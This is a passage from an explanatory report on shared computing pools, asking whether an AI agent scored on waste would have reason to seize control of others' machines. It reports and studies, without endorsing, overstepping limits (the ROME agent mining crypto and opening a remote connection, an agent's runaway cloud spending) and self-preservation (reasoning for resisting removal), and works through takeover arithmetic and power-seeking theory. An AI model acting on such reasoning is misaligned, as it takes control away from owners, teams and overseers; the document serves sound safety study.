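Large groups of agents can do much better than one when time is short and computing is plentiful. *Agensh* (2026) gave self-organizing groups of agents six hours on each of five difficult software tasks. On average, one agent passed 19 percent of the tests and 128 agents passed 29 percent. On one task, 1,024 agents passed 55 percent, compared with 34 percent for a single agent. The groups had no central planner, but comparing them with a single agent can't show whether a planner would have helped.

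*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic report in which a coordinator with several helpers scored 90.2 percent higher than a single agent on research tasks. According to Anthropic, teams of agents use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents use about 4 times as many. *PACE* (2026), which combines nine studies, finds that teams have no consistent advantage if the single agent may try repeatedly or has the same total budget. An optimizer might therefore use hundreds of agents if it had to finish quickly, but only one if it had to save electricity.

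Sharing information well can reduce this extra work. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), agents read one another's messages in a common store. Going from one agent to 16 raised the score on a web research test from 38.1 to 65.3 percent. Eight agents took about 5.4 times as many turns in total as one agent, rather than eight times as many, because each could use what the others had found.

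But larger groups still have to spend more of their effort on communication. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes groups of agents trained to earn a shared reward. The agents came to send most private messages through a hub, while still following what the others posted publicly. As the groups grew, their code output rose more slowly than the number of agents, and their public communication rose faster. The agents still had costs of the kind Coase described even though they shared a reward, whereas Dai expected shared aims to remove most of the costs that stop firms from growing.

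## Does an optimizer told to cut waste have a reason to take control itself?

In the cases so far, people decided how much control to centralize. An AI agent told to cut waste could study the same pools and prices, and one of its options might be to take control itself. It has a reason to if its score depends on how other people's resources are used and if control would save more resources than taking it would use. Whether it would act on that reason also depends on what it can do and what else it values.

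### Different goals, similar means

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His standard example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a transcript of a talk on the paper, he predicts that a powerful version would resist being switched off, because it can't play chess while off. It would also try to get more space, time, energy and matter, because nearly every goal is easier to reach with more of them.

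Besides this drive to acquire resources, Omohundro describes a drive to use them efficiently. For example, a chess robot that finds a faster algorithm plays better from then on. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), from Omohundro's website, lists trade, manipulation, theft and force among the ways a system might get others' resources.

The drives to acquire resources and to use them efficiently serve the same goal for a chess robot, but they can conflict for an agent told to minimize waste, because any machine it acquires but doesn't need may count as waste. Permission to schedule another team's jobs takes up no machines, however, so such an agent could have a reason to seek authority over many machines while running as few as possible.

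The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized Omohundro's idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals because these would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. His list includes staying in existence, improving one's own reasoning, finding more efficient technology and acquiring resources. Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading because people can pursue a goal without having a drive to do so. For example, they file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with many other aims.

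Bostrom also describes agents for which acquiring resources may not be worthwhile. Some lack the technology to get resources easily or to turn them into anything useful. Others face competitors about as powerful as themselves. The thesis therefore allows for weighing the benefits of acquiring resources against the drawbacks in each case.

### Taking resources from another region

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) tests Omohundro's argument with a mathematical model. At each step, an agent allocates resources among the regions of its world, and the allocation determines what it can do in each region. Its actions may use up resources or produce new ones. Each region's final state has a score, and the agent carries out the plan with the highest total.

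The main theorem concerns a region whose state doesn't affect the agent's score. Suppose the agent can take resources from that region and recover whatever it uses to get them, much as a solar panel eventually returns the energy that went into making it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this a "cheap lunch". If the resources would let the agent do better elsewhere, then every optimal plan includes taking something from the region.

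A second version of the theorem covers an agent that cares somewhat about the region. Suppose an agent can finish 100 jobs with its own machines and 130 if it also takes a neighbouring team's. The takeover ties up five of its own machines for a while and then releases them. If the difference between the best and worst outcomes for the neighbour matters to the agent as much as 20 jobs, it still takes the machines, because it gains 30 jobs by doing so. If the difference matters as much as 40 jobs, the theorem no longer determines what the agent will do.

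These results depend on the strong assumptions that the agent always finds the best plan, can act in each region independently, and is never worse off with more resources. The last assumption suits a chess robot better than an agent that minimizes waste, whose score may fall if it holds idle machines. The theorem still applies if the agent gains only authority, or if the machines it takes allow it to switch off others. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real systems must rely on approximations, so the model is a better guide to what a very capable agent would do than to when a limited one would start doing it.

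### Power as the average value an agent can reach

The model of regions applies to one agent with a known score. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, looked for results that hold for most possible goals. They define the power of a position as the average, over many goals, of how well an agent could do from there:

power = (1 − d)/d × average of (best attainable value − reward for the present position)

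Here d, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. The formula leaves out the present reward because the agent can no longer influence it. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as d approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is permanently switched off gets the reward of that one state, which averages 1/2, so its power is 1/2. If it can choose between two states and stay in the better one, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With nine states to choose from, its power is 9/10. Each additional option adds power, but less than the one before.

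Turner and colleagues proved that keeping options open is optimal for most goals in certain environments. They start with any set of rewards and count all the ways of assigning them to different states. Suppose an agent can end up in one of three states: switched off, running in cluster A, or running in cluster B. If the rewards are 3, 1 and 0, there are six ways to assign them. Being switched off earns the 3 in two of these, and the agent does best by staying on in the other four. Under the theorem's conditions, the smaller set of end states is never best in more assignments than the larger set, whatever the rewards.

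The proof covers agents that behave optimally in a finite environment. It is more direct evidence that these agents tend to avoid being switched off than that they tend to take other people's resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, and they write that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

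### When options can't be ranked

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) makes fewer assumptions about the environment and the agent's goals, and describes each position by the set of lotteries it offers. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible final outcome. One position gives more power than another if it offers all of the other's lotteries and at least one more.

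Tarsney then imagines an agent with random goals. Every outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, and it isn't indifferent to everything. It always picks the lottery with the highest average value according to its goals. Given a free choice, this agent is more likely to take a position with more power than one with less, though the extra lotteries that power offers may be of no use to it. If the more powerful position's set of lotteries extends the other's in every direction, the agent almost certainly chooses that position, and would accept a small risk to get it.

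Many real choices require giving up some options to gain others, and in those cases it may be impossible to say which position gives more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, and the other three are then equally likely. In the other position, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

| Agent's goal | If it can rule out one outcome | If it can favour one outcome |
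|---|---|---|
| Avoid the one bad outcome | Succeeds for certain | Succeeds with a chance of 5/6 |
| Get the one good outcome | Succeeds with a chance of 1/3 | Succeeds with a chance of 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the first position, while one that is hard to please prefers the second. Tarsney uses an example like this to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

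The difficulty shrinks when the power available is close to absolute, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent can do better than absolute power by its own standards, so nearly all would be tempted by near-absolute power unless they already expected a very good outcome or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. If future agents instead live among many others and none can hope to dominate, Tarsney thinks the convergence thesis may be of little use in predicting what they will do.

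Tarsney also leaves open the question of when one agent's gain in power is another's loss. If friends ordering pizza are all willing to go along with anyone's suggestion, each has complete power over the toppings. Conflict arises when they want different toppings and won't give way. Similarly, two teams sharing a pool of machines can each get what they ask for when demand is low, but they conflict when both need the last machine.

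### From one pool to two

An agent told to cut waste doesn't have random or unknown goals, so its reasons for seeking control can be worked out directly. Suppose it controls pool A and could also get control of pool B. By the imitation argument, it could run each pool just as a separate controller would, so

least waste with A and B together ≤ least waste in A + least waste in B

If the agent's score covers both pools, controlling both is worth at least as much to it as controlling A and leaving B to an equally good separate controller. In Tarsney's terms, the agent gains options and loses none. But this compares positions the agent already holds. An attempt to get control could fail, and the owners might respond by taking away pool A. The agent's options before and after the attempt are then no longer nested, so the theorem can't rank them.

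The example of the ten teams shows roughly how the gain might grow. If the teams start with separate machines, the second team to join a pool saves 35 machines and the tenth saves 50. Suppose an agent manages one team, and taking over each of the others costs as much as 40 machines. The agent would be 5 machines worse off after taking over one team and 4 worse off after two. It would break even after three and gain 50 machines after all nine. It would therefore start only if it considered the whole sequence rather than one takeover at a time. An agent that already managed five teams would gain from every further takeover.

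Before an agent would act on this reasoning, four more things have to be true:

1. Its score depends on how the other teams' machines are used.
2. It can find a way to get control and has the access to carry it out.
3. The saving from control, compared with the best alternative, is larger than the cost and risk of getting it.
4. Nothing else it values, such as obeying its owners or respecting other teams' permissions, outweighs that saving.

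Borg's scheduler doesn't meet the first two conditions. A language-model agent with a command line and a general instruction to cut a company's costs might meet both. Whether it meets the other two depends on how the owners would respond to a takeover and on how developers trained the agent.

### Waste can't fall below zero

Most of the gain in the ten-team example comes from pooling, so the example overstates the value of control. If the teams already share their machines under an agreed rule, a controller with perfect forecasts can save at most the pool's headroom of about 190 machines, and a realistic saving would be much smaller.

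This ceiling limits how much risk is worth taking. Suppose the company would respond to a failed takeover by splitting the pool into ten separate stocks, which would need 410 more machines. If success would save the full 190 machines, a takeover is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above 410/600, or about 68 percent. If success would save only 20, the chance must be above 95 percent. These thresholds are the same over a longer period if the gain and the loss would last equally long.

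Limiting what an optimizer can gain from taking control doesn't entirely remove its incentive to do so. Bostrom considers an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to check that there are 32, and then to check the checks. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the agent would continue as long as it had nothing better to do and checking had no downside.

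An efficiency objective weakens Bostrom's argument because checking uses machine time, which the objective counts. Suppose an error would waste 20 machines for an hour, and a further check would occupy one machine for an hour. The check is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of the error by more than 5 percentage points. A full count would also include the machines the agent uses for planning. But if the score leaves out the machines that do the checking, perhaps because they belong to another department, Bostrom's argument applies again.

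The ceiling also offers less protection as agents become more capable. Saving 20 machines might not justify a takeover that takes months and will probably fail, but it could justify one that takes seconds and almost always works. So a limit on waste affects whether a takeover is worthwhile, but it can't ensure that the effort and risk will always outweigh the gain.

Some efficiency objectives have no ceiling. Suppose the company rewards an agent for each machine it saves, instead of for keeping waste low in a fixed set of pools. Each additional pool the agent controls then offers new savings, and the worst-run pools offer the most. The agent could also earn more reward by letting a pool become wasteful and then cleaning it up.

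### When the incentive runs the other way

An agent scored only on its own pool may try to get rid of work instead of taking over other pools. Suppose an agent manages 160 machines and keeps 80 for one job with unpredictable demand. Another department could run the job, but its machines are less suitable, so it would need 100. Handing the job over would halve the agent's count, but the company as a whole would need 20 more machines. Holding the total amount of work constant in the score wouldn't prevent this unless the agent's share were also held constant.

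A narrow score can also give an agent a reason to seek partial control over other people's machines. The agent could cut its stock from 160 machines to 100 and take machines from a neighbouring team whenever it ran short. This would improve its score, but the neighbour would bear the shortages and total waste might not fall at all. The agent would benefit from the right to take machines on busy days but would have no reason to manage the neighbour's work.

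An objective that rewards low resource use without requiring any work could make an agent shrink. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists using as few resources as possible as an exception, a goal that would limit an AI's growth and power. Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) says that the drives don't apply to some "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, but that these goals aren't relevant to most real systems. A company might still give an agent such a goal by accident if it rewarded a low electricity bill and forgot to specify the work.

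### Agreement or seizure

Even an agent that cares about every team's waste may do better by negotiating than by taking control. Suppose an agreement to share machines would save 400 machines but use up the equivalent of 5, while taking control would save 410 but use up the equivalent of 30. The agreement would then save a net 395 machines, compared with 380 for the takeover. If the teams resisted, a takeover would also use up resources on both sides, which a full efficiency score would count as waste.

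Some critics of Omohundro's argument go further and expect powerful AI systems to become cooperative because trade is useful for many goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that in their model an agent trades only while it gains more by trading than by taking. In the example, if the agent became capable enough to take control while losing 10 machines, a takeover would net 400 and the agreement 395.

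Being able to reach an agreement therefore weakens the claim that control saves more than the best alternative, especially while the parties have similar power. But the agent might break an agreement once it no longer needed the others, unless it valued keeping its word or the teams could still punish it. Bostrom makes a similar point about relying on an agent's instrumental reasons to keep it well behaved, since its behaviour could change as soon as its situation did.

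### Useful to a goal, or likely to be pursued?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that discussions of AI risk often run together:

- **Goal Realization.** Certain means would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.** They would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

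Thorstad, a philosopher, points out that money would help him with many of his goals. He still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent might likewise recognize that control would reduce waste and still not take it.

The calculations about pools support only the first claim, and only for the goal of cutting waste. They don't show whether an agent has other values that would hold it back. They also give little reason to expect an agent to keep expanding without limit, because merging pools that are already large saves little. Savings from larger pools would therefore be a poor explanation for an optimizer seeking power over a whole society.

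An agent could have a better reason to seek power over the people who can switch it off. If removing the agent would split a shared pool back into ten separate pools, an agent that cared only about waste would have a reason to stay in charge. It could gain by weakening its owners' control even if it had no use for more machines. How far it went would depend on how likely the owners were to remove it, how much it would lose by resisting, and what else it valued.

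Those who defend the catastrophic claim often argue that developers will fail to give AI systems the right values. Thorstad discusses two ways this has happened in simple systems. One agent, rewarded for leaving few dry tomatoes in view, learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that such errors occur but doubts that they would grow large enough for an agent to accept the loss of human control in pursuit of its goals.

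One of Thorstad's reasons is that language models understand what people mean much better than those simple systems did. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons. The model could recognize an obviously terrible plan in conversation, but this is weak evidence about what an agent with administrator rights would do during a long task, especially if the harm were less obvious.

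Taking over another team's machines would also require a much smaller error in the agent's values than disempowering humanity would. The developers might have taught it to avoid hurting people but not to treat a colleague's quota as binding. Thorstad's objection is therefore stronger against the claim that an agent would disempower humanity than against the claim that it would overreach modestly inside a company.

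### Does counting goals predict behaviour?

Thorstad also challenges the way Turner and colleagues count goals. Suppose a designer replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as counting different numbers of sheep. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most sets of rewards favour entering it. If that seems absurd because the sheep-counting states are so alike, then counting states is a poor way to predict whether an agent would avoid being switched off.

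The same problem arises with shared machines. If an analyst lists one way of leaving the other teams alone and ten ways of using their machines, most assignments of rewards favour a takeover. Most assignments favour restraint if the analyst instead distinguishes a hundred ways of leaving the teams alone, even though the agent's situation is the same.

Thorstad also objects that rearranging someone's values doesn't show what that person might easily have valued. A person who would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her doesn't have that preference by luck, even if most rearrangements of their values would favour some crime. Their upbringing made good values likely, and training could do the same for an AI agent. This objection challenges the inference from what most conceivable goals would favour to what actual agents will do. It doesn't affect a calculation for an agent whose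 objective is known, such as one that only minimizes waste.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives more support to part of the convergence thesis. Gallow finds that even if an agent's desires are random, rational choice favours options that leave less to chance and options that preserve the agent's desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds some tendency to keep options open, but argues that disempowering people need not do that, because it could leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

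This objection also applies to a shared pool. The teams know things that the agent doesn't, such as which of next month's projects might be cancelled. If the agent takes control by force, they may stop telling it, or inflate their requests. With less information, the agent might not be able to run the second pool as well as the teams did. Gallow's point therefore weakens the argument's opening assumption that a controller of two pools could always do what separate controllers would have done. An agent that could observe everything it needed would be less vulnerable to this problem.

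Gallow also warns that some definitions make the value of power trivial. If power means the ability to achieve one's ends without sacrifice, it is useful by definition. Tarsney replies that his results follow from simple mathematics but still show that an agent may make a sacrifice or take a risk to gain power. The results also cover other goals on Bostrom's list, such as survival. An agent that survives can usually still do nothing, so it has at least the options it would have had if it were destroyed.

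The reply supports the claim that power is often useful, but it doesn't establish how often agents will seek it at someone else's expense. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of actual AI systems will resemble random ones, and he isn't sure that reliable alignment will be difficult. He adds that the exact probability may matter little for safety, since even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be alarming.

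An agent might also dislike the act of taking control, whatever its results. Tarsney suggests that someone who knew nothing about the agent's values should consider this aversion as likely as an attraction to control. Developers can know more, because they can train an agent to respect permissions and then test whether it does. The theorems can't predict how well that training will work.

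## What have AI systems done when they managed or shared resources?

Companies have let AI systems write scheduling rules, run cooling equipment and rent cloud machines, and researchers have watched language-model agents draw on a shared resource. These cases are useful evidence because the theorems about power-seeking can't predict how real systems behave. But the systems with an efficiency objective had almost no way to gain more control, so their good behaviour is little evidence of what an agent would do if it could gain more.

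### A scheduling rule written by AI

In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. Google used it to improve how Borg chooses a machine for a waiting job. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the new rule had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity worldwide.

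The rule tries to avoid stranding capacity. For each machine with enough room, let c be the share of its free processor capacity that the job would take, and let m be the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and a higher score is better. The last two terms add up to 2 if c and m are equal and to more if they differ, so the rule favours machines where the job would use up processors and memory at the same rate. Suppose a job needs 4 cores and 16 gigabytes. On a machine with 8 cores and 32 gigabytes free, c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. On a machine with 5 cores and 64 gigabytes free, they are 0.8 and 0.25, and the score is about −4.6. The second machine would be left with 48 gigabytes of memory but only one core to use it with, so the rule prefers the first.

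AlphaEvolve could change only this formula. Borg scores only machines that can run the job, so a bad formula could waste capacity but couldn't put a job on an unsuitable machine. Before adopting the new formula, Google tested it in simulations, including on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve hadn't seen. The formula is a few lines of code that an engineer can read and check.

The saving came from a better rule inside a scheduler that was already centralized, and nobody gained control over any machines. Several schedulers sharing a pool of machines, as in Omega, could presumably use the same rule, because it depends only on the job's request and each machine's free capacity.

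By May 2026, Google was using AlphaEvolve regularly on its infrastructure. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system found better rules for managing cached data in two days, a task that had previously taken people months. The system also improved how Google's Spanner database reorganizes stored data, which cut extra data writes by 20 percent. Anant Nawalgaria, a product manager at Google, writes that the company made AlphaEvolve generally available to cloud customers in July 2026.

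*Optimization Problem Solving Can Transition to Evolutionary Agentic Workflows* (2025) describes a system that used the same approach to evolve rules for placing virtual machines, based on records from Huawei's cloud. A full search took 200 to 300 rounds of about two minutes each, or roughly 7 to 10 hours. This was a research test on recorded requests, whereas Google uses AlphaEvolve's rule to run its jobs.

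When an AI system only writes rules, people still decide whether to use them. But searches this quick could produce new rules faster than engineers can study them, leaving the engineers in the position of Aghion and Tirole's overloaded boss.

### An AI system that ran the cooling

DeepMind and Google gave AI more direct control over cooling in Google's datacenters. In 2016 they built a system that advised operators on how to save energy. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes its successor, which changed the settings itself. Every five minutes, it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use, and chose the ones that would use the least energy within its safety limits.

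At launch, the energy needed per unit of cooling was 12 percent below its historical level, and after nine months it was about 30 percent below. A comparison with the past can't rule out other causes, such as changes to the equipment. The figure also covers only cooling, so in the earlier example of a site that draws 120 units and delivers 100 to its servers, a 30 percent saving would cut the total by at most 6 units, or 5 percent.

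Several checks limited what the system could do. It discarded any action with a low confidence estimate and checked the rest against limits the operators had defined. A separate system at the datacenter then checked each action against its own limits before carrying it out. Operators could return to ordinary control at any time. Google also kept the permitted range of settings narrow, accepting smaller savings in return for reliability.

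The operators asked for the move from advice to direct control because carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, and they wanted to know whether Google could get similar savings without it. Gamble and Gao also expected to widen the permitted range as the technology matured. The pursuit of efficiency did shift control towards an AI system here, but people made the change to save their own time, and the system did nothing to obtain control.

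Operators also learned from the advisory system that they could sometimes save energy by spreading the cooling load over more machines instead of consolidating it on fewer.

### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when several AI agents share a resource and none is in charge. In its simulation, GovSim, five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The agents then see everyone's catch and discuss it, and the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If less than 5 tons remain, the stock collapses permanently.

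The agents can safely catch half the stock each month, which is 10 tons each when the lake is full. If they each take 12 instead, the first month leaves 40 tons, which grow back to 80. The second leaves 20, which grow to 40, and in the third month the lake can't supply the 60 tons they want. Each agent catches 120 tons over a year if they all keep to 10 a month, but only 20 if they empty the lake in the first month.

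Two other versions of the game use the same arithmetic but replace the fish with grass for sheep or clean water in a river that factories pollute. Piatti and colleagues ran each of the three versions five times per model, so each model's survival rate covers 15 runs.

| Model | Runs that lasted all 12 months | Average months survived | Average amount per agent, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 | 66 |
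| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 | 59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 6.6 | 62 |
| Qwen 110B | 20% | 4.5 | 36 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 | 32 |
| Eight weaker models | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 | 20 to 24 |

Discussion helped the agents, who mostly used it to agree on limits at or below the safe level. When Piatti and colleagues removed it for four of the better models, overuse rose by 22 percent. In another experiment, they added a sentence to each agent's memory stating how much everyone could take before the stock began to shrink. This raised average survival by four months and the average amount per agent by 29 units. Piatti and colleagues present this as a form of moral reasoning, in which agents ask what would happen if everybody did the same, but the sentence also gave the agents the correct number, which they would otherwise have had to work out.

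Poor calculation probably caused much of the waste. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch without discussion, no model chose a sustainable amount more than 30 percent of the time, so a single controller running on one of these models might also have emptied the lake. Giving the models a shared number and letting them talk prevented part of the loss without putting anyone in charge.

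These arrangements were fragile when one participant had different aims. Piatti and colleagues let four copies of GPT-4o fish together for three months, then added a newcomer told to maximize its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that survived the year fell from 53 to 33 percent, and catches became much less equal. In one successful run, the original agents persuaded the newcomer to take less, but they could not force it to. Because no agent could take charge of the lake, GovSim can test whether agents overuse a resource but not whether they would try to control it.

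Current models are far more capable than these, so the survival rates are mainly of historical interest. Later studies use the same game under different conditions. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) reuses the five-agent game and the added sentence. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses groups of three or five agents running on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen3 32B or Llama 3.3 70B. It assigns relations between the agents and varies which agents are linked, for example by linking them all to a single central agent. All the agents in a group run on the same model, so a difference in ability can't explain why one comes to lead or exploit the rest.

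### Why might an agent take more than it needs?

An agent outside a simulation might use too much computing because nobody set a limit or told it that machines cost money. It might also have learned to acquire resources out of habit, perhaps because having more often helped during training. Or it might seek control because control would help it achieve its current goal, as the instrumental convergence argument predicts.

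These explanations lead to different expectations. An agent that only lacks a limit should stay within a budget once it has one. An agent that takes extra resources out of habit should do so even in tasks where they are useless. An agent that seeks control to achieve its goal should do so more often when control would help more, and may try to keep that control when people want it back. More than one explanation can apply to the same case, and an agent may also make a mistake.

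### The mining incident at Alibaba

The developers of ROME, an AI agent for programming tasks, discovered that an agent had used their processors without permission. According to their technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged traffic from the training servers. Some of it looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money, and some looked like attempts to reach other parts of the internal network.

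The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the alarms kept recurring at times that matched training episodes in which an agent was running code. The logs showed that the agent had started these actions itself. In one case, it opened a remote-access connection to an outside computer. It also diverted graphics processors from training to mining. It hadn't been asked to do any of this and didn't need to do it to complete its tasks.

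ROME is a fairly small model, with 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*. The incident wouldn't have required an especially powerful system. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the researchers tightened the model's restrictions afterward. They also created training examples to teach agents to stay within their permissions.

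The developers call the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful actions. *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes this to mean that the agent wanted money to help with its task. Several readers objected that the report describes no such reasoning. One also noticed that the report describes the incident in a section on preparing training data, and suggested that the agent may have been another model producing examples for ROME.

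Another reader quoted a follow-up statement attributed to Alibaba that gives a more ordinary explanation. According to the statement, the model was asked to investigate unusual processor use on a server and simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create something suspicious to investigate. The quotation is second-hand, and it fits poorly with the report's statements that the actions had nothing to do with the task and that real processors were used for mining.

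The developers matched two independent sets of records, so the evidence that an agent exceeded its permissions is fairly good, but the evidence about why is poor. The repeated alarms could reflect a learned habit or a type of task that came up repeatedly, and outsiders would need to see the tasks, the rewards and the agent's logs to tell which. The remote connection could have weakened the developers' control, but this doesn't establish that the agent opened it for that purpose. The report also doesn't link the behaviour to any instruction to save resources, and mining took computing away from training.

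### A cloud bill of $6,531

In May 2026, an AI agent asked to join DN42, a network where volunteers practise running the technology behind the internet. According to the main account, *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* by network engineer Lan Tian (2026), the agent's operator wanted an index of the network by the following week, when the agent's access to Amazon's cloud would expire.

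According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent rented five large machines with 48 virtual processors each, along with load-balancing equipment, so that it could scan at 20 gigabits per second and keep going if something failed. Each machine could carry 22.5 gigabits per second, so one would have met the agent's target and a second would have covered a failure. The agent then ran its set-up instructions repeatedly, and each run created another copy of everything.

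The operator noticed about a day later, when a charge of $6,531.30 appeared on their card. Amazon later reduced it to $1,894. Members of the network estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

Poor cost limits explain most of this case. The agent had unrestricted permission to rent machines, and Amazon's billing data can lag by up to a day, so an alert based on spending would have come late. The agent did follow its instruction not to write code in shared repositories without permission, and it told the network's administrators about this rule when it asked to be registered. It might have respected a spending limit too, but this one example doesn't guarantee that.

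The oversized plan could also reflect a habit, since spare machines are good practice in many business settings, but one incident isn't enough to tell. The repeated set-up looks more like a mistake, because the duplicate machines didn't serve the plan. InfoQ's account contains no sign that the agent wanted control of anyone else's machines or tried to keep its own when the operator objected.

People may also have increased the bill. Lan Tian's article has sections titled "Gaslighting the AI Agent" and "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic", which suggests that some members of the network tried to waste the agent's resources.

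The story is also hard to verify. Logan Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, notes that it rests on Lan Tian's account and the operator's statements, because outsiders can't freely check the original messages. One member of the network suspected a scam from the start, and the email that reported the bill also asked for donations. The sum is therefore less certain than the retellings suggest.

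Large bills don't require an agent with unusual motives. InfoQ also describes a three-person company that normally paid Amazon $10 to $15 a month but was charged $14,000 for a single day after attackers stole its access keys. People took the resources in this case, but the keys gave too much access and the warning again came too late. Amazon's customers can prevent some of this by blocking expensive types of machine, or by setting an alert that arrives within minutes of someone starting one.

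### What would show an agent seizing control to cut waste?

None of these cases shows an efficiency objective causing an agent to seize control of a shared resource. AlphaEvolve and the cooling system had efficiency objectives but stayed within the roles that engineers gave them. The agents in GovSim had no way to seize control. The agents in the Alibaba and DN42 incidents took or rented too much computing power, but neither was trying to reduce waste across a shared pool.

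To test this directly, researchers could give an agent that goal and a realistic way to take over another team's machines, and tell it clearly that it lacked permission. They would vary only how many machines a takeover would save. If the agent took over in 20 of 100 runs when this saved nothing and in 22 of 100 when it saved 30 machines, that would point to a habit or to confusion about permissions. If the counts were 1 and 40 instead, the saving would be the likely cause.

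The researchers could then add a spending limit or offer an agreement that saved nearly as much. If takeovers stopped, the lack of a limit or an alternative would explain much of the behaviour. They could also withdraw the agent's access partway through and record whether it tried to regain access. An agent that suspected a test might behave better than usual, so the company and its machines would have to seem real.

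## Can owners pool resources and keep control of their shares?

Owners can pool their machines without appointing a controller if they agree on who pays for the shared spare capacity and who goes without in a shortage. Game theorists and engineers have worked out rules for both. Under some of these rules, every owner does at least as well in the pool as alone, so no one needs the power to force owners to join.

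### Dividing the savings

Together, the ten teams need about 190 machines of headroom. If they split this equally, each team provides 19 machines instead of the 60 it would need alone. No group of teams would gain by leaving to form a smaller pool, because k teams by themselves would need 60√k machines, or 60/√k each. That is 27 each for a group of five and 20 each for a group of nine.

Game theorists call a division of costs stable if it passes this test for every possible group, and they call the set of all stable divisions the core. If c(M) is what a group M would pay by itself, the members' payments must add up to the whole pool's cost, and for every group M

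payments by the members of M ≤ c(M)

An equal split can fail this test when the teams differ. If one of the ten has a standard deviation of 2 machines instead of 20, it needs only 6 machines of headroom alone. An equal split would charge it for 18, so it would leave. The teams can avoid this by charging each one according to how its need moves with the total:

headroom charged to a team = 3 × covariance of its need with the total / standard deviation of the total

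Covariance measures how strongly two quantities rise and fall together. The steady team now pays for 0.2 machines and the others for just under 20 each. This rule is stable even if the teams' busy days tend to coincide, because a group's combined charge equals the headroom it would need alone, multiplied by the correlation between its need and the total. A correlation is never above 1, so no group is charged for more headroom than it would need alone. A team whose quiet days fall on the others' busy days may have a negative charge, in which case the others pay it to stay.

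Hartman, Dror and Shaked (2000), in *Cores of Inventory Centralization Games*, proved that a stable division exists for shops that order stock together and whose demands follow bell curves. Hartman and Dror (2005), in *Allocation of gains from inventory centralization in newsvendor environments*, reported that if the shops have different costs for unsold stock or for running out, there may be no stable division (an empty core), and ordering together may not save anything.

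The core may also be empty if the members divide each period's actual costs instead of the expected ones. Suppose, as before, that a machine costs $1 a day and each missing one costs $100. If all ten teams need 120 machines on the same day, the pool of 1,190 is 10 short, and the day costs $2,190. Separate teams with 160 machines each would have paid $1,600 in total and had no shortage. However the teams divide that day's bill, at least one of them would have been better off alone. The members therefore have to agree on charges in advance, as with an insurance premium, and keep to them on bad days.

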